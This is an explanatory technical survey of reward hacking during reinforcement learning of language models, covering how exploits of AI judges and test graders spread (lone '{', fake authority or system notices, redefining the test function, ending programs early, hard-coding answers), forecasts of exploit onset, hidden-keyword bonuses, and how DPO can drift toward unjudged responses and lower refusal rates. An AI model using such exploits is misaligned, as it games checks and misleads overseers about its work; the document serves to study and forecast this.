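The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges. It gives the chance that a score ranks an exploited kind above an unexploited one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Acceptance alone does nearly as well as exposure on this measure, because a string that the judge always rejects can't spread however often the model writes it. Exposure is much better at predicting which of several accepted strings will spread first. In five of the twelve runs, the first exploit to spread had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

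A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to whether the policy would learn to exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of another judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was right on 97.9% of a balanced set of ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

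The runs started from only three models, so the twelve successes are not independent confirmations. The results don't show that the two factors deserve exactly equal weight, because giving log propensity anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.67 times the weight of log acceptance would also have ranked every first exploit correctly.

Onset came sooner at higher exposure. For the twelve first exploits, the researchers fitted

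ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x,

where t is the onset step and x the exposure. That is roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, so halving the exposure doubles the wait. The growth law for rare exploits derived earlier has the same form. Lyu and colleagues explain it by a roughly fixed number of rewards that an exploit needs before it takes hold. In these runs the number was between 234 and 804. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

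### Predictions recorded before training

A formula may fit finished runs better than it predicts new ones, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before each of ten more runs. Four of these repeated earlier runs with a rule blocking one exploit. Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of the four, and acceptance alone predicted it in none. In two of the four, the rule blocked the exploit that had won the earlier run, and another took its place only 10 and 20 steps later than the original onset. Patching an exploit that a run has already found may therefore gain very little time.

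In the other six runs, the researchers planted only two exploits, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one exploit while acceptance alone, or propensity alone, favoured the other.

| Judge | Favoured exploit (exposure) | Other exploit (exposure) | Predicted onset, with 90% range | Actual onset | Onset of the other exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
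| Qwen2.5-Math | claim of authority (3.33) | claim of proof (1.35) | 82 (44–153) | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math | claim of authority (3.37) | claim of proof (0.89) | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | claim of proof (3.23) | fake system notice (1.43) | 84 (45–158) | 60 | none |
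| Qwen2.5-Math | claim of proof (3.66) | fake system notice (1.55) | 74 (40–139) | 50 | none |

The favoured exploit took hold first in all six runs, and every onset fell within the predicted range. The onsets came at 62% to 73% of the central predicted step, so the formula seems to predict onset too late when fewer exploits compete.

In three of these runs, the other exploit spread later and had replaced the first by step 300. Each time, the judge accepted the second exploit more often. Early in a run, most responses are ordinary attempts, so an exploit that the judge often accepts easily earns more than the average reward. Once one exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that exploit's acceptance rate. Another exploit can then earn a positive advantage only if the judge accepts it more often and the model still writes it. In the first run in the table, the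 judge accepted the claim of proof 90% of the time and the claim of authority 61%, but the model had stopped writing the claim of proof, so it did not replace the claim of authority. Exposure at the start therefore predicts which exploit spreads first, but not necessarily which one is most common at the end.

### Why exploits spread only on hard problems

Problems counted as hard if the original model had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times. There were twelve pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some exploits didn't spread on easy problems even at exposures as high as 9.4, for which the timing formula predicts onset at about step 28.

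The advantage explains most of this. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, an accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This is the GRPO formula from earlier, except that the software computes the standard deviation with 7 in the denominator instead of 8. In the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, which gives an accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. Each accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but the exploit would still count about twice as much under those.

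Exposure also ignores the condition, explained earlier, that an exploit must earn more than the average response to spread. Lyu and colleagues combined this condition with propensity in a second score,

p(a − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)),

where q₀ is the share of the starting model's responses that the judge accepts. This score separated exploited from unexploited kinds slightly better than exposure did, at 0.993, mainly because it gave low ranks to the exploits that never spread on easy problems. It also accounts for the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked exploit. Exposure had favoured the fake system notice, but the judge accepted that notice only 30% of the time and accepted 26% of all responses, so writing it gained the model almost nothing.

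The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar effect in programming, with an exploit that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen3-4B on problems where it could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests, which is exploit B of the coding example. They counted a run as hacking once exploits outnumbered correct responses, or once correct responses fell below half their original rate. Every run without a monitor ended up hacking when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% did with easier problems, of which it could initially solve 49%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems.

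Training found the exploit without the special fine-tuning that the judge experiments needed. A coding model that must write a program for an unseen test function may well write its own test function.

### Hidden keywords and the learnability of the honest task

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) used an even smaller model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, and a much simpler exploit. The reward included a hidden bonus for using a particular word. It was

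(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score,

where the visible score measured how well the response followed the instructions in the prompt, the hidden score was 1 if the word appeared and 0 otherwise, and w was the weight of the bonus. The prompt never mentioned the bonus. Each run had 100 steps of 128 responses and cost under a dollar.

The company has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells hosted reinforcement learning, priced per token (Prime Intellect, *Releasing Lab*), and it used the study to launch a programme of free credits for people who run similar experiments on its platform.

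The researchers tested how the starting rate affects onset by asking the model for a story about an ancient forest and rewarding one word per run. Because the grader always rewards the word, its exposure, shown here in the third column, is its starting rate multiplied by the 128 responses in a step.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with it before training | Exposure | Steps until half of all stories had it |
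|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2.0 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

The company concludes from this that no exploit is too rare for training to find and that rare ones are "just slow". It also describes the relationship as logarithmic above a rate of about 1%, with each doubling of the rate saving three to five steps. It describes the relationship as flatter below 1%, but the table shows that it is steeper there. Going from "Ocean" to "Midnight" saves about 15 steps per doubling, and going from "Tuesday" to "Copper" saves more than 55 steps for a single doubling.

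The lowest rates are also uncertain. The six percentages match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 stories out of 640, so the rate for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 25,000 to nearly 1 in 100.

Rewarding a rare word sometimes changed much more than that word. When the target was "Tuesday", "iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points more common, as the model moved from fairy tales toward adventure stories where a weekday fits. Rewarding "copper", which was nearly as rare, changed little else. That word fits easily into a forest story, for example in a mention of a copper key.

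In another set of runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the researchers varied how hard it was to raise the visible score.

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | 0.67 rising to 0.95 | 58 |
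| Average over seven checks | 0.72 rising to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the model could not improve at the visible task, either because it already had the maximum score or because it almost never scored. A rule forbidding the letter "v" also made the word spread more, even though "silver" breaks that rule. The rule made the visible score harder to raise, and the model learned to collect the bonus instead.

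Dividing by the spread of rewards, as GRPO does, can produce this pattern. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 0.1 and one response in a group of eight contains the word. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, using the word raises a response's advantage by about 0.55. If all eight visible scores are equal, only the bonus makes the rewards differ, and the division increases the word's effect to about 3.0.

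These results seem to conflict with those of Lyu and colleagues, who saw no exploitation on easy problems. The difference comes from how the exploits were rewarded. Their judge gave the same reward of 1 for either a correct answer or a successful exploit, so a model that could already solve a problem gained nothing by exploiting the judge. The hidden word added a bonus to the response's score, so it raised the reward even when the rest of the response was perfect. Bypassing a test suite is like exploiting the judge, since a program that already passes the tests gains nothing from it. Flattering a reward model for a few extra points is more like using the hidden word, and making the honest task easier may not protect against it.

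The company also tried adding instructions. When the 1B model was told not to write about metals or metallic colours, the exploit took off at step 41 instead of step 64. When the model was told it could optimise for any scoring pattern, the exploit took off at step 51. With a 3B model, the ban moved the takeoff from step 66 to step 53, but with the permission the exploit didn't take off within 100 steps. The company suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the word "not". This is only a hint that such warnings can backfire, because there is one figure per condition and the permission had opposite effects on the two models.

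A trait that earns a bonus should also spread faster if it is already more common in successful responses, because both parts of the reward then favor it. In a study of AI judges with known biases, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B a bonus for one of four traits, such as praising its own answer or using certain words. It compared the odds of each trait in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses, and it took hold at steps 460 and 478 on the two datasets. Traits that were about equally likely in both kinds of response took hold between steps 68 and 116. A trait counted as having taken hold once both the bonus and the trait's share of high-scoring responses had passed set thresholds. The traits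 also differed in other ways, so six runs can't show how much of the delay was due to the difference in odds.

### Whether any exploit is rare enough to be safe

Lyu and colleagues and Prime Intellect both found that rarer exploits take longer, but their results differ on how much longer. "Tuesday" started out about 50 times rarer than "Forgotten" and took about nine times as many steps, whereas the inverse law predicts about 50 times as many. The difference in absolute step counts is even larger. The formula from the judge experiments predicts about 1,500 steps for an exposure of 0.2, but "Tuesday" had nearly reached half of all stories by step 100.

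Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times as high, though part of that difference may be because it usually trains a small set of added weights, which tends to need higher rates. It also used a single prompt for the forest stories, so every reward reinforced the word in the same setting, while the judge experiments used over 2,000 problems, each with its own honest answer to learn. Either formula would need a calibration run before being used with a different training recipe.

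The runs without planted exploits were too short to refute the claim that training finds rare exploits slowly rather than never. At an exposure of 0.03, the inverse law predicts onset after about 10,000 steps, and those runs lasted 300. But the keyword experiment doesn't establish the claim at such low rates. All fourteen kinds of empty answer together appeared in about 1 in 9,200 of the untouched model's responses, while "Tuesday", the rarest word the company tried, had a measured rate about 15 times higher.

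Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rarity more carefully in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another. Switching is the intended solution, not an exploit, but training still has to find it from a low starting rate. The researchers could set that rate because they wrote all the pretraining data.

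They found that the best predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switches and wins. If a single rollout does so with probability q, a group of N rollouts contributes

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With about 35 such groups over a whole run, the model had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was about one in ten with 10 groups and about nine in ten with 80. A second success within the same group added little. When the behaviour is very rare, a group hardly ever contains two successes, so the number of groups with a success is almost the same as exposure summed over the run.

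When the pretraining data showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. At the rate of 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as much training. Extending a run can therefore teach a model an exploit that had looked too rare to be learned. In the runs that didn't learn the switch, however, training reduced its already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because using the familiar tool kept earning rewards.

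"No safe rarity" is therefore a sound warning against treating a low rate as safe regardless of how long the run is, but training does not steadily amplify every rewarded behaviour that has a non-zero probability. In two of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, the bonus never led to reward hacking within the run, and they suggest that the traits were too rare. With a fixed training budget, an exploit can be so rare that most runs will miss it, and competition from honest work can make it rarer still.

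### A forecast for the three coding exploits

The example run from the first section has 256 rollouts per step for 300 steps, on problems that the model can't solve. Suppose the developer has measured the rates given there. The exposures follow directly:

| Exploit | Rewarded exploits per step | Over 300 steps, if the rate stays the same | Onset by the formula of Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
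| A, hard-codes the answers | 256 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.77 | 230 | about step 370 |
| B, replaces the test function | 256 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.23 | 69 | about step 1,300 |
| C, ends the program early | 256 × 0.000001 × 1 = 0.00026 | 0.08 | after more than a million steps |

Exploit A should spread first, if any does. B could later overtake it, because the tests accept B three times as often. Once A fills most groups, about 30% of responses pass, and B, which replaces the test function, still beats that average. But B can only overtake A if the model still writes B by then. C probably won't affect this run, since the chance that any of the 76,800 rollouts contains it is about 7%.

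The ranking of the exploits is more reliable than the predicted onset steps. The formula puts A's onset after the end of the run, and an exposure of 0.77 is well below 1.92, the lowest at which any exploit took hold in the main judge experiments. But the 90% range around step 370 runs from about 200 to 690, and the formula predicted onset too late in all six runs with two planted exploits. Based on the count from the puzzle experiments, A would be almost certain to take off, and B would have about an 85% chance if it had no competitor. A developer should therefore treat A as a serious risk within 300 steps, without relying on any particular onset step.

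A can't spread on problems where the model's honest attempts already pass more than 30% of the time, so the developer should group the prompts by how often the starting model passes and make a separate forecast for each group.

Sampling error matters too. In 4,000 samples, A would appear about 40 times, B about 4 times, and C almost certainly not at all. With 4 occurrences, B's exposure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.6, a range just about narrow enough to rank B below A.

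Multiplying an exploit's average propensity by its average acceptance rate can also mislead, because a model may write the exploit mostly on problems where it works. Suppose the model hard-codes answers in 2% of its responses to half of the problems, where hard-coded answers pass half the time, and never on the other half, where they would pass 10% of the time. The average propensity is 1% and the average acceptance rate is 30%, so the product is 0.3%, but rewarded exploits actually make up 0.5% of responses. Running the real grader on the sampled responses and counting the rewarded exploits avoids this error, provided the exploit is common enough to count.

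### Exploits that the forecast can miss

The table leaves out exploits that nobody listed, but the developer can still estimate the total exposure of all exploits with the stricter grader recommended earlier. The estimate is the share of sampled responses that pass the training grader but fail the stricter one, multiplied by the number of rollouts per step. This total also includes honest mistakes that the training grader rewards. If it is much larger than the sum for the known exploits, and honest mistakes don't explain the difference, the list is missing something.

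Very low rates are harder to measure. If an exploit never appears in 4,000 samples, its rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300. For an exploit like C, which the grader always accepts, that rate would mean an exposure of 0.19, almost as high as B's. Showing by plain sampling that C's rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million responses, 39 times as many as the run itself. If the exploit is a fixed string, the developer can instead compute the model's probability for the whole string, which worked as well as sampling in the judge experiments. The average probability per token did little better than guessing, because it favours repetitive text. Code exploits can take many forms, so the probability of one exact version is only a lower bound on the rate. Importance sampling, which makes the exploit more likely and then corrects the estimate for that change, can measure lower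 rates than plain sampling.

Finally, all these measurements describe the starting model, and propensity changes as soon as training begins, so the initial rate doesn't determine when an exploit will start to spread. In Deng and colleagues' two-exploit runs, the exploits that took over had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, and looked unlikely to spread by that number alone. In the coding example, if training on hard-coded answers made the model ten times as likely to replace the test function, B's exposure would rise from 0.23 to 2.3, three times the starting exposure that had made A seem more likely to spread.

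## Choosing between fixed preference data and fresh samples

The forecasts so far assume that the model writes new responses at every step and that the grader scores them. In much preference training, the developer instead collects pairs of responses once, asks people or an AI judge to choose the better response in each pair, and trains on the same pairs for the whole run. An exploit that isn't in the pairs earns no reward, even if the grader would always have accepted it. The model can still become more likely to write it, because the loss on the pairs barely constrains the probabilities of all other responses.

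### What the DPO loss leaves open

The best-known method for fixed pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. Its derivation starts from the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression is

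π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

so every policy has an implicit reward for which it is the best policy. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, assumes that a rater prefers response y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference. The DPO loss on a pair is the negative log of that probability:

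−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ).

With the reference model fixed, the loss depends only on how likely the policy makes y⁺ relative to y⁻. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the dataset contains one pair, in which the rater chose the first response over the second. Policies with probabilities (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) both make the first response twice as likely as the second, so both have a loss of about 0.41 at β = 1. Yet the second policy gives the third response, which nobody judged, 97% of the time.

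The two policies have KL divergences of 0.06 and 0.94 from the reference model, so a penalty computed on the policies' own responses would distinguish them. DPO's derivation uses that penalty, but its loss uses only the responses in the dataset.

Online training would sample the third response and have it scored. At the same β, if the grader scores the first response 0.69 higher than the second, the optimal policy is (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) when the third response scores the same as the second, and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) when it scores 4.57 higher than the second. Online training therefore corrects the drift if the third response is bad and the grader scores it low, but reinforces the drift if the response is an exploit that the grader scores high. The correction can be slow. A policy that gives the third response 97% of the time gives only that response in 78% of groups of eight, and the advantages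 in those groups are all zero.

Conflicting labels constrain the policy even less, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show with a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. If one rater prefers the first of three responses and another prefers the second, the loss is lowest whenever the policy makes those two equally likely. A policy that splits its responses evenly between them therefore minimizes the loss, and so does a policy that always gives the third.

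### How probability reaches responses that nobody judged

Training does not reach all policies with the same loss equally easily. If each response has its own logit, a gradient step on the preference pair raises the first response's logit, lowers the second's by the same amount and does not change the third's. If the three responses start out equally likely, their probabilities are 0.45, 0.23 and 0.32 by the time the first is twice as likely as the second, so the third has become slightly less likely. For the third response's probability to rise to 0.97, something has to raise its logit, and updates to the shared parameters of a neural network can do that.

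Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied a symptom of this called likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the preferred responses lose probability too. They produced it by training on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" also lost probability, but mainly to harmless variants of itself.

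Their explanation starts from how a language model computes logits. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector, and each token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training on the pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other's. Suppose the three words' vectors differ only along a scale from refusal to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden vector toward agreement. If the three words start out equally likely and only the hidden vector moves, "Yes" is eight times as likely as "Never" by the time "No" is twice as likely. The probabilities are then 0.18 for "No", 0.09 for "Never" and 0.73 for "Yes". By the time "No" is ten times as likely as "Never", "Yes" has about 99%.

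For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors. They sum the vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score predicts displacement. When they trained models on subsets of 512 pairs chosen by this score, preferred responses lost more probability in the subsets with higher scores. The number of edits between the two responses, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

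The same effect made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts after safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained it on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly compared similar texts, as with "No" and "Never". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses also raised it, but by less.

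No grader had rewarded a harmful answer in that experiment, so the failure was not reward hacking, and searching the labels for errors would not have revealed it. It happened even though the model had written every response in the dataset. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) define learning as on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and they treat whether the data are fixed as a separate question. By that definition, the refusal pairs were on-policy only at the first update.

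Similar drift occurs in much smaller models. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose among three actions at each branch of a tree. The network first learned to imitate one preferred sequence, then trained on a single preference between two sequences. They tried DPO and two related methods, IPO, which applies a squared loss to the same difference of log ratios, and SLiC, which applies a hinge loss to it. All three moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, and both sequences in the pair became less likely.

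The drift is sometimes an improvement. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) described each of 100 responses by 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 that did not include the best response. DPO and an online method both lowered the average log probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response. The compared responses shared enough features with the best one that its reward could be predicted from them. A fall in the probability of preferred responses therefore doesn't prove that training failed. The developer has to sample from the trained model to see which responses became more likely.

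### The comparisons of 2024

Most direct comparisons of offline and online preference training date from 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones. They showed that overoptimisation, where further optimisation makes the model worse, still happens without an explicit reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three losses and seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell, as in earlier experiments with explicit reward models. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The models had seen each example at most once by then, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the early peak. Larger models and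 those trained with IPO were less prone to the decline.

Part of the decline resembles an ordinary exploit, in which DPO amplifies human raters' tendency to favour longer answers. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones. Correcting the loss for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline. With DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs, so these usual training metrics were of little use for detecting the decline.

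Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of the data source by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. A preference model with 11 billion parameters served as the true reward and relabelled the pairs in four public datasets. Offline runs trained directly on those pairs. Online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged fresh responses from the policy. Both overoptimised, but online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers tuned the settings for the offline runs but used a single configuration for the online ones, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

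They then tested whether online training does better because it sees a wider range of responses. They saved all the data from an online run and trained a new model on it offline. Training on the data in its original order reproduced the online run. In random order, the same data were hardly better than the original pairs on three of the four datasets, and closed much of the gap only on the fourth, a set of chatbot conversations. A little shuffling did no harm, so it seems to matter that the responses come from a model close to the current one, though not necessarily the current one itself. When the researchers replaced IPO with simple fine-tuning on the winning response, the shuffled data did about as well as online training, so the importance of order depends on the loss.

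Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with PPO, the online method that GRPO simplified. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and safety, and scored its responses with separate evaluation models.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness, relative to a released model |
|---|---|---|
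| None after general fine-tuning | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs whose responses have the same safety label | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

The third row shows the benefit of starting from a model whose responses resemble the data. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement in the fourth row to less noise and controversy in the labels. The improvement is also consistent with likelihood displacement, since two responses with the same safety label are more likely to be similar. Iterated DPO, which repeatedly samples and labels new pairs, matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful.

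The largest gap was in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Code Llama with 34 billion parameters could generate 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. It solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterated DPO and none after DPO. The DPO pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not written by the model, and the trained model produced many meaningless fragments of code. Running the tests on a few fresh responses during training would have revealed this failure. But with small batches and no normalisation of advantages, PPO lowered the share of introductory problems solved on another benchmark from 38.6% to 18.0%.

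These experiments measure the value of fresh samples when their scores are mostly sensible. None of them tested online training with a grader that had an easy exploit.

### Coverage that real data lack

Song and colleagues explain the gap between offline and online methods in terms of coverage. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

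for every policy π, every prompt and every response. Because π could be a policy that always writes y, the reference model has to give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. Under this condition, they prove that a DPO policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most an amount of order C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the reference model's responses.

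A language model technically satisfies the condition, since a softmax never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, and at least one of them must have a probability of 10^(−470) or less. C is then at least 10^470, so no achievable accuracy makes the bound useful. The proof of optimality is valid, but no preference dataset comes close to the coverage it would need.

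They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Their construction uses three responses, and the reference model never gives the third. A policy can underestimate the rewards of the first two by √ε each and move the leftover probability, 1 − e^(−√ε/β), to the third. If each reward is underestimated by 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so its score on the penalized objective is minus infinity. With a real model the divergence would be finite, but if the reference probability of the third response is tiny, nearly as much probability can still move to it.

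For online training, Song and colleagues need only partial coverage, which bounds the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned reward is at most R′ in absolute value, the policy that maximizes the online training objective has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β. Its shortfall from the optimum is then of order C′√ε, where C′ is the largest ratio among policies within that distance and ε is the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's responses.

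This condition is much weaker, but it doesn't exclude rare exploits. In the coding example, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit on KL divergence is 20 when β = 0.1. A policy that always uses exploit C, ending the program before the tests run, has a divergence of 13.8 from a model that writes C once in a million responses. This policy is well within the limit, so C′ is at least a million. The test suite's average squared error on the starting model's responses is about 0.0039, with a square root of about 0.06. The bound is therefore of order 60,000 or more, for a reward that can't exceed 1. Making C a thousand times more common takes a KL divergence of only about 0.006.

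Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can allow very large ratios, and that they haven't shown that online training needs partial coverage. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests that coverage isn't the whole explanation, since the same responses gave worse results in random order.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues conflicts with the theoretical prediction that the best policy under these offline methods improves on the policy that produced the data. They generated new pairs with a strong policy from the end of online training, labelled them with the model that served as the true reward, and trained the weaker starting model on them offline. The trained model was only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policy that had generated the data. They suspect that the prediction failed because its proof assumes that the data-generating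 policy gives every possible response some probability (full support), which does not hold in practice.

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find with a reward model trained on a dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, and that PPO can't find some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. DPO can therefore end at the same exploits of a learned reward model that PPO can, and at others. In their counterexample, the dataset has one preference between two responses, and a policy that minimises the DPO loss gives a third, unseen response 90% of the time. Song and colleagues object that such constructions assume deterministic preferences and arbitrarily large reward errors, and their own proof avoids both assumptions. Like the earlier theorems, this one covers all minimisers and doesn't show which of them a training run will approach.

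### Sampling without scoring, reweighting and iteration

If the problem is that the KL penalty applies only to the dataset, one remedy is to compute it on fresh responses. Song and colleagues do this in HyPO, which trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and samples unscored responses from the current model only to compute the penalty. In summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% against human summaries and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. In a chat experiment, DPO lowered the starting model's average MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO's win rates were still below those published for PPO.

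In the three-response example, HyPO would penalize a move to (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) without any information about the third response, so it would discourage an excellent answer as much as an exploit. A developer who distrusts the grader may see that as an advantage, because the grader's errors on new responses would not affect the run.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, avoid fresh samples altogether. They expand the loss around the starting model and find a squared term that acts like a KL penalty. The match is exact when the responses come from the current policy. With fixed responses, it holds only near the start and weakens as the policy moves away. They therefore multiply each pair's loss by

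(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) × (π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)),

which corrects for how much more or less often the current policy would produce these two responses. They cap the weight because a few huge ratios could otherwise dominate an update. In a calculation with four possible responses, the gradient of the uncorrected term could even point away from the KL gradient when β was small, while the weighted version stayed closely aligned. They report less overoptimisation than with other offline methods, especially when the KL constraint is weak.

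The correction is exact only on average over all the responses the reference model could give. For the policy (0.02, 0.01, 0.97), the pair's weight is 0.06 × 0.03, or about 0.002. Using this weight as a plain multiplier almost stops training on the pair, which slows further drift. But reweighting the first two responses can't supply a judgement of the third.

Iterated training obtains that judgement in batches. The developer samples pairs from the current model, labels them, trains on them, and repeats with the updated model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes this as turning DPO into an online algorithm. The shuffling results support working in batches, since they suggest that slightly outdated data work nearly as well as fresh data.

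Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove how much iteration can help. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target and its samples cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative. To reach an error of ε, iterated DPO needs on the order of C ln(1/ε) comparisons, while a method limited to pairs from the starting model needs at least order C/ε². For ε = 0.01, C is multiplied by 4.6 for iterated DPO and by 10,000 for the limited method. C measures coverage in terms of features instead of whole responses, and it can still grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. The paper also proposes a hybrid that mixes in pairs chosen beforehand to cover the features well, which in theory needs only two rounds and avoids the dependence on C. In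 experiments with language models, iterated DPO improved steadily and outperformed its offline version.

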